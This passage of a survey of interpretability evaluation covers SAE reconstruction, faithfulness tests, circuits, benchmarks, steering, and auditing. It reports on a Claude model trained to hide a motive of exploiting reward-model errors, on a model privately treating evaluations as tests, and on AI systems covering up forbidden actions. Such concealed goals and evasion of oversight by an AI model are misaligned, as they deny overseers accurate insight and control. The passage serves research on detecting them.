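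The source of the nonlinear part is still unknown. Candidates include concepts that occupy curved surfaces and dense components that no short list of directions can capture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that curvature may only mean that an SAE needs more latents for a finer approximation, not that some error must always remain. It also notes that papers use "dark matter" for different quantities, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

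*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that reconstruction error also differs substantially between layers, and links these differences to the geometry of the activations. The same number of latents may therefore leave much more unexplained in one layer than in another. According to the paper, researchers had fitted the standard formula for how this error changes with SAE size, but only at one layer of GPT-4.

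## Faithfulness, or whether the features account for what the model computes

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. A dictionary could cover every concept on a list with a well-labelled latent and still give an unfaithful explanation, because the model might produce its output in a way that the latents and labels don't describe. Researchers usually test faithfulness by intervening, or changing something inside the model, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

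An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful to what the model computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper on following a model's computation step by step, gives an example from arithmetic. The researchers concluded from the passages on which one latent fired that it stood for sums ending in 5. It fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which is an earlier step in the calculation. They could catch the mistake because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can test a latent labelled "harmful request" on every relevant input.

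### Loss recovered

The most common test of an SAE's faithfulness is to run the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of its real activations. This raises the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. To put the rise on a scale, researchers compare it with the damage from deleting the activations altogether:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_SAE) / (L_deleted − L_model)

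Here L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_deleted is its loss when researchers set the activations to zero (zero ablation) or to their average (mean ablation). A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0 means it increases the loss as much as deletion does.

Leask and colleagues give both versions for the eight GPT-2 dictionaries in their stitching experiment. The last column below, calculated from the zero-ablation scores, shows how much each doubling reduces the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover.

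| Dictionary size | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss recovered (mean ablation) | Reduction in unrecovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.915 | 0.876 | |
| 1,536 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 32% |
| 3,072 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 22% |
| 6,144 | 0.965 | 0.949 | 22% |
| 12,288 | 0.971 | 0.958 | 17% |
| 24,576 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 14% |
| 49,152 | 0.978 | 0.967 | 12% |
| 98,304 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 9% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest, and loss recovered rises from 0.915 to 0.980. The 97,536 extra latents cut the unrecovered share about fourfold, from 8.5 percent to 2.0 percent, though the improvement can look negligible when reported as a gain of 6.5 percentage points.

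Both readings are correct, but the fourfold figure depends less on the researchers' choices. The unrecovered share is (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_deleted − L_model), and the denominator is the same for every dictionary, so it cancels when we divide one dictionary's share by another's. Switching to mean ablation changes the gain from 6.5 points to 9.4, but the unrecovered share still falls about fourfold.

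Even on the generous reading, a 128-fold increase in the number of features comes with a fourfold reduction in damage, and each doubling helps less than the one before. Some of the early improvement may come from the rise in L0, from 35 to 42 over the first two doublings, rather than from the larger dictionary.

Scores from different models are hard to compare. A Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 16,384 latents recovers 0.983 of the loss, slightly more than the GPT-2 dictionary, which is six times as large. Like reconstruction error, loss recovered doesn't test whether people can understand the latents.

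### The same loss in units of compute

Gao and colleagues, who trained the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, think zero ablation is too easy a comparison. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute (the computing power used in main training) a model would need to reach the same loss. Their dictionary scores 98.2 percent on the zero-ablation measure, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

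These figures describe the same rise in loss, but they look very different because large increases in compute bring fairly small improvements in loss. Suppose that ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss by a tenth. An SAE that raises the loss by 11 percent would then cancel out the benefit of 90 percent of the compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is considerably weaker, so the 10 percent figure means that what the SAE misses matters a good deal, though not that it misses 90 percent of what GPT-4 represents.

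The compute measure is easier to interpret than loss recovered, but using it requires a series of comparable models, or saved versions of one model from different points in training. Outsiders rarely have either for a commercial model. The GPT-4 figure also covers only one layer, and replacing the activations in every layer would probably do much more damage.

### Rewriting a layer from its labels

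Loss recovered uses the SAE's exact activations, so it can't show whether the written labels are good. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the labels directly in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They reasoned that if a label explains a latent, someone with only the label should be able to predict the latent's activations well enough to keep the model working.

Their main experiment used a transcoder, which has the same structure as an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP block from its input, so it can stand in for the block. It replaced one block in Pythia 160M and had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on each token. The test had four steps:

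1. A language model wrote a label for each latent.
2. Llama 3 8B read each label alongside a passage and predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the latent would fire on the last token.
3. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions for each latent to match the distribution of its real activations, then kept the 32 highest.
4. They fed these predicted activations into the rest of the transcoder and measured the model's loss.

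With 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions. Using the transcoder's own activations raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25 percent of the data. With activations predicted from labels, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on only 10 to 15 percent. The team could have reported 32,768 labelled features, even though predicting activations from those labels gave about the same loss as setting the block's output to zero. A residual stream SAE gave similar results.

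The main problem was false positives. Predictions based on the labels were correct for about 80 percent of inactive latents. Since 32,736 latents are inactive on any token, about 6,500 would be wrongly predicted to fire, compared with the 32 that do. Even at 99 percent accuracy on inactive latents, there would be more than 300 false positives. Rescaling removed most of the false positives, but also many correct predictions.

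This is a hard test, and the labels were at some disadvantage because each was a single sentence, the model making the predictions was small, and the rescaling relied on a limited sample. When Paulo and Belrose used a better estimate of the distribution, the rewritten model did beat deletion.

More recent descriptions do better on an easier test. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe what they found. A model then used each description to predict the neuron's strong activations. Substituting these predictions for the deleted neuron repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by deleting it. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. But the figure is for single neurons, and small errors in thousands of descriptions could add up if a whole layer were replaced.

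### Circuits built from features

Researchers can also test whether a circuit, meaning a few units and the connections between them, explains one particular behavior. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the circuits that Pythia 70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Let m be the model's average preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in log probability. The faithfulness of a circuit C is:

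faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the score of the whole model, m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is held at its average value, and m(∅) is the score when everything in the model is held at its average value. The formula has the same form as loss recovered with mean ablation, but it covers one task instead of all text.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two latents, either of which is enough to produce the right verb. A circuit containing only one of them would have a faithfulness of 1, but so would the rest of the model, which contains the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats such arrangements as OR gates, and combines interventions that corrupt parts of a model with interventions that restore them to find both components. Marks and colleagues test completeness by applying the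 faithfulness formula to everything outside the circuit, where the ideal score is 0.

Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the performance, while getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds. Some of this difference may come from the search method, since *RelP* (2025) found more faithful neuron circuits in the same model by estimating differently which units matter.

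The comparison also favors SAEs because their circuits include "error nodes", which contain whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and each one can carry far more information than a neuron. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the model performed much worse. The circuit they studied in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the behavior.

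### Replacing every MLP block

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLP blocks at once with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The resulting "replacement model" has latents in place of neurons but keeps the original attention layers, which move information between tokens.

The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the score.

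To study a single prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back in, which makes the output match the original model's exactly. They then draw an attribution graph showing how the input tokens, active latents and errors influence one another and the output. Any influence that comes from an error node is unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of errors.

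The replacement score is stricter because gaps accumulate along a path. If 20 percent of every node's input comes from errors, the completeness score is 0.80. But only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the influence can be traced back through two steps, and only 41 percent through four. (A high completeness score is good here, whereas in the test by Marks and colleagues the ideal is 0.)

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt about patent examiners, using two dictionaries with the same number of latents.

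| Dictionary | Latents | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 10 million | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 10 million | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two versions have the same number of features and nearly the same completeness scores, but the cross-layer version traces much more of the influence back to the input, probably because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, its paths averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders. Across their test prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching to the cross-layer design brought the biggest improvement, while adding latents brought "large but diminishing returns".

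Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, also held the dictionary size fixed, training several cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with 32,768 latents per layer. The established design left 32.2 percent of the variance unexplained, while theirs left 27.1 percent with 20 percent fewer latents active per token. Their design also had higher replacement and completeness scores. Most of the 5.1-point reduction in unexplained variance came with the switch from a sparsity penalty to TopK, and only about 0.6 points came from letting the transcoder divide its active latents freely among the layers.

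A replacement model could match the original model's outputs perfectly and still work in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models' workings match, and they test it by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers. The largest dictionaries had better reconstruction than smaller ones but did slightly worse on this test.

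The scores also don't measure how well a graph explains attention, because the method takes as given which tokens the model attends to. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to latents for the letter B. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

A graph also has to be small enough to read. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default settings reduced it to 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a 27-node version scored 0.58.

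### Smaller circuits in weight-sparse models

Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

Their main measure is the size of a circuit at a fixed loss, and a smaller circuit counts as progress. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task at a target level, then counted the remaining connections. At the same target loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that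 predicts code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. The model still did each task when the researchers held everything outside that task's circuit at its average, and did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

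The best evidence of faithfulness is that a circuit led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the task. One model computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A merely plausible explanation would be unlikely to predict such a specific mistake.

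These results come from small models and simple tasks, and the researchers picked the three circuits they studied by hand partly because those circuits looked simple. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to reach the frontier. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding parts of a model at their average value is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

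Later papers report similar success with other models built to be interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model trained on children's stories. In 14 of 15 additional examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median was 12. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

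### When a share and a count disagree

The November 2026 debate over neurons shows that even a good test of faithfulness can give opposite impressions, depending on whether researchers report a share or a number. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons are needed by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many "expert" MLP blocks. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This result concerns how many neurons matter on each token, and is separate from Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job.

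The 92.2 percent figure excludes a "shared expert" that Tigges and colleagues did not prune and that processes every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12 percent to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. Either way, most neurons are dispensable on any particular token.

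inneratom-ai's comparison of 23 open models allowed each of them the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. The table shows the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with totals calculated from the other two rows.

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of neurons needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | Down by 43% |
| Number of neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | Up about 20-fold |
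| Total neurons | about 37,000 | about 1.3 million | Up 36-fold |

Researchers can ignore nearly four-fifths of the larger model's neurons on a typical token, which makes it look easier to interpret than the smaller model. But it still has about 20 times as many neurons left to explain, so by that count it looks much harder. In the other three families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons left to explain also falls while their number rises, though only by 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

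The share better measures whether neurons are sparse, while the number better measures how much work it would take to explain the model's behavior on a token. Neither shows that larger models are less cleanly organized, because larger models can do more and may need more neurons to do it.

A similar conflict appears when researchers enlarge a dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders with about 32,000 to a million latents on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. As dictionary size increased, the number of latents that reappeared with a different seed rose from 9,800 to 22,000, but their share of all activations fell from 29.6 percent to 13.7 percent.

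Many of the reproducible latents each closely matched a single neuron, and these "neuron features" were also the most faithful. When the researchers made small changes to the input, the neuron features responded much as the original MLP block did, while the other latents often didn't. But only 10,500 of the 22,000 reproducible latents in the largest dictionary were neuron features, so other latents can be reproducible too.

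Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLP blocks with their most active neurons and a small trained correction. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the blocks with transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the blocks' output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

Transcoders were still much better than neurons at isolating very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching unit and checked the text on which it fired most strongly. The transcoder's latent fired on the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while neurons almost never did.

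## Usefulness, or whether features help people do something with a model

The fifth assumption behind treating a rising count as progress was that accounting for more of a model lets people do more with it. Many uses of features look impressive until one asks what else could have done the same job. Features are therefore useful for a task only if people do it better with them than with the best method that doesn't use them:

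usefulness = (best score with the features) − (best score without them)

Suppose a latent for abusive language detects 80 percent of abusive comments. If a simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled comments detects 90 percent, with no more false alarms, the latent adds little for anyone who has those labels.

Most tests of usefulness involve one of four tasks. Detection means using the model's activations to recognize a concept in a text. Steering means changing the model's output by changing its activations, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge, such as dangerous biology, without damaging the rest. Auditing means finding out whether a model has a hidden flaw and what causes it.

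### Eight evaluations of the same SAEs

SAE designers usually judged new SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains on that measure carry over to other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They used the same text in the same order for every SAE, then ran eight evaluations on each.

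| Evaluation | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Whether the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a label predicts which passages activate a latent |
| Absorption | Whether the main latents for a letter account for all the words that start with it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can pick out a known concept such as sentiment |
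| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject but not others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact |

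RAVEL, for example, copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The test for spurious correlations starts with a classifier that has learned gender as well as profession, because the two were correlated in its training data. The researchers zero out the 20 latents most closely linked to gender. If those latents contain all the information about gender and nothing else, the classifier gets better at identifying professions.

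SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight evaluations, and they led by 30 to 40 percent on absorption and spurious correlations. The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered, but its largest SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent.

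Making the dictionary 16 times larger generally improved loss recovered and label scores in every design. But it also worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and made most designs worse at removing spurious correlations. A team could therefore report 16 times as many features, with better labels and reconstruction, from a dictionary whose latents were worse at isolating a concept.

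The decline remained when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents they deleted. This addresses the possible objection that deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. However, they trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, which may be too few for the larger dictionaries, so longer training might reverse some of the decline.

The benchmark is also limited because most of its tests need concepts with reliable labels, which cover only a fraction of any SAE's latents. In Pythia 160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. The best L0 also differed between tests, although values from 50 to 150 were a reasonable compromise. The paper advises against combining the eight results into a single score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

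### Comparisons with simpler methods

Ranking SAEs against one another doesn't show that they are useful in the sense defined above. In SAEBench's sparse probing test, SAE latents did significantly better than single entries of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. Single entries are a weak baseline, though, and other methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained specifically to separate facts scored 0.87, while the fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with frozen SAEs scored 0.72 on the same kind of test.

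Three other projects compared SAEs with strong alternatives in 2025, and the results were mostly discouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and on ordinary activations, in conditions that seemed likely to favor the latents, such as few labelled examples or many wrong labels. The classifiers trained on latents did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. In AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, methods that learn from labelled examples detected concepts better than SAEs did, and asking for a concept in the prompt steered models better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results, including on detecting harmful requests, when it made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

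A common reply is that these tests skip the hard part, which is knowing what to look for. To train a classifier for harmful requests, someone must already know that such requests matter and have examples of them. An SAE needs neither, and its main attraction is that it might reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. Finding unknown concepts would then be a fairer test than classifying known ones. This reply works well for auditing, where the flaw is unknown by definition. It is weaker for harmful-request filters, because companies that build them know what they want to catch and can collect examples.

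Even without labelled examples, people have alternatives to an SAE. Shone and Dunlap selected ordinary MLP neurons in open models by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, which required no labelled examples or further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

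If choosing neurons better increases their usefulness, it does so without adding any units. An SAE's additional latents justify training it only if they are more useful than both the model's existing neurons and classifiers.

### Interpretability scores and steering

Interpretability and usefulness may still rise together, even if other methods currently do better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, covering every combination of three models, five designs and six L0 values. They then compared each SAE's average label score with how well its latents steered the model.

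To steer with a latent, they added its direction to the activations:

x_steered = x + α m d

Here d is the latent's direction, m is a scale such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the intended concept (C), followed the user's instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

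score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0, so an answer that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0. If all three ratings are at least 1, the score is at least 1. Without any selection of latents, average scores were only 0.13 to 0.17, depending on the model. If these are averages of the scores for individual answers, at most about one answer in six was rated at least 1 on all three.

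To compare the two rankings, Wang and colleagues used Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is:

τ = (pairs of SAEs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

A τ of 1 means that the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, and a τ of 0 means that interpretability doesn't predict steering. Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was about 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE therefore steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

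Arad and colleagues had found that most latents are bad for steering, so the comparison might be unfair to SAEs with a few very good ones. To find the latents that steer best, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the log probability of the model's most likely next token. If that token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the change is log 0.5 − log 0.25, or about 0.69. They ranked latents by the size of the change, tried several groups, and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

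This raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues' method, which selects latents by how much they promote particular words, scored 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 on the same three models. But the link with interpretability almost disappeared. The table gives τ before and after selection.

| L0 | τ, all sampled latents | τ, selected latents |
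| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each L0 has only 15 SAEs, and 0.54 is the only figure for a single L0 that clearly differs from zero. It suggests that interpretability may be a decent guide for very sparse SAEs. Before selection, τ averaged 0.17 across the six L0 values, so some of the overall correlation probably exists because L0 affects both scores.

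The drop to 0.08 is weaker evidence than it looks. The steering score now covers only the selected latents, while the interpretability score still covers the whole SAE, so the study doesn't show whether the latents that steer best are themselves hard to interpret. Keeping the best of several groups may also inflate the steering scores and make their ranking noisier. The label score is also crude. In SAEBench's version, the scorer sees 14 passages, 10 of them chosen at random, so for a latent that rarely fires, a scorer that always answered "no" would be right about 71 percent of the time.

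Every SAE in the study had the same dictionary size, about 16,000 features, so feature counts can't account for the differences in how well they steered the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score after selection ranged from 0.24 for one design to 0.52 for another.

### Finding a planted flaw

Auditing a model with a planted flaw is a better test of whether features can reveal something unexpected, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The most informative recent example compares SAEs with a method that doesn't use a dictionary.

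*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing activations in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Both parts are first trained on text summaries, because without this step some early versions produced garbled text that still reconstructed activations well.

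An NLA can write any description of up to about 500 tokens and has no latents, so it has no feature count. The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations, but even that figure was a poor guide to usefulness across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

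The audit used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive to exploit errors in the reward model that scores answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.

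The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won only if its report identified the common cause, so finding the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that didn't. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents. Thousands more latents for recipes and doctors would have raised the feature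 count without making the audit succeed.

The NLA's success is an advance on a hard task, but an auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights contained information about the invented study, and it could in principle describe things the activation doesn't encode. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which probably helped reports based on NLAs. The researchers did check the grader against their own judgments of 22 reports.

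The NLAs' descriptions also contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. For one passage about Korean history, a description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned the broad topic rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means.

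One such hypothesis led to a practical fix. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker before anything in the prompt suggested it. The team then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The case shows that an NLA can help, but not how much, because nobody ran the same investigation without one.

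The same is true of a detection task with no labelled answers. Anthropic used NLAs to study tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding. In 16 percent of cases, the NLA descriptions showed signs that the model represented the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. The figure was below 1 percent for ordinary conversations. The first figure rose when researchers steered the model toward the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away, which is good evidence that the descriptions track something real. But Anthropic did not compare NLAs with a simple classifier, which it acknowledges might also work.

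NLAs require a lot of compute. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and running an NLA on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs take much less compute to run, so they may remain the better choice for monitoring large amounts of text.

Researchers can also make SAEs easier to use by giving people less to read. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers trained SAEs on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. This left far fewer active latents to inspect and captured more of a transcript's high-level traits. Shone and Dunlap reduce the work by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The neurons that differ help an auditor find hidden behaviors.

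### Tasks or understanding

These results contribute to a dispute about what interpretability researchers should aim for. Google DeepMind's team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for judging research by whether it helps with concrete tasks. Leo Gao, who was first author on OpenAI's papers about GPT-4's SAEs and about weight-sparse models, defended the older goal of understanding networks in depth in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

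Anthropic has since moved toward the pragmatic side. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behavior to its cause. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to investigate why AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalize.

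The main advantage of tasks is that they make failure visible. SAEs had good label scores and reconstructions for years, but comparisons with simple classifiers quickly showed that these didn't translate into better detection. Researchers who rely on depth of understanding need another check against fooling themselves, such as predicting something new. Gao and colleagues did this when they used a circuit for closing brackets to predict a mistake on long lists. No existing task would have shown the value of that work in advance, and it might never have been done if funding had gone only to methods that already beat simple classifiers.

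Choosing tasks is also difficult, because a method can outperform others for reasons that won't apply elsewhere. In one version of the auditing test, the agent could search the model's pretraining text. It often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so an NLA provided no benefit. When the agent could also search the later training data, it did worse, because it spent most of its time looking there. A ranking based on the first version would favor plain text search, which is the right tool if documents explaining the flaw exist and the auditor has them, but real flaws may not come with such documents.

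A score can also miss the harm a method does. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered 16 models to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. SAEBench's unlearning test uses multiple-choice questions to check that the model keeps its other knowledge, so it may miss the same kind of damage.

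Unlearning scores can also overstate success. Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by whether the model starts getting dangerous questions wrong. Shone and Dunlap looked at the neurons in models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some appear to work like a backdoor. A model with hidden knowledge could get the same score as a model without it, but could give dangerous answers again if someone found a way around the block.
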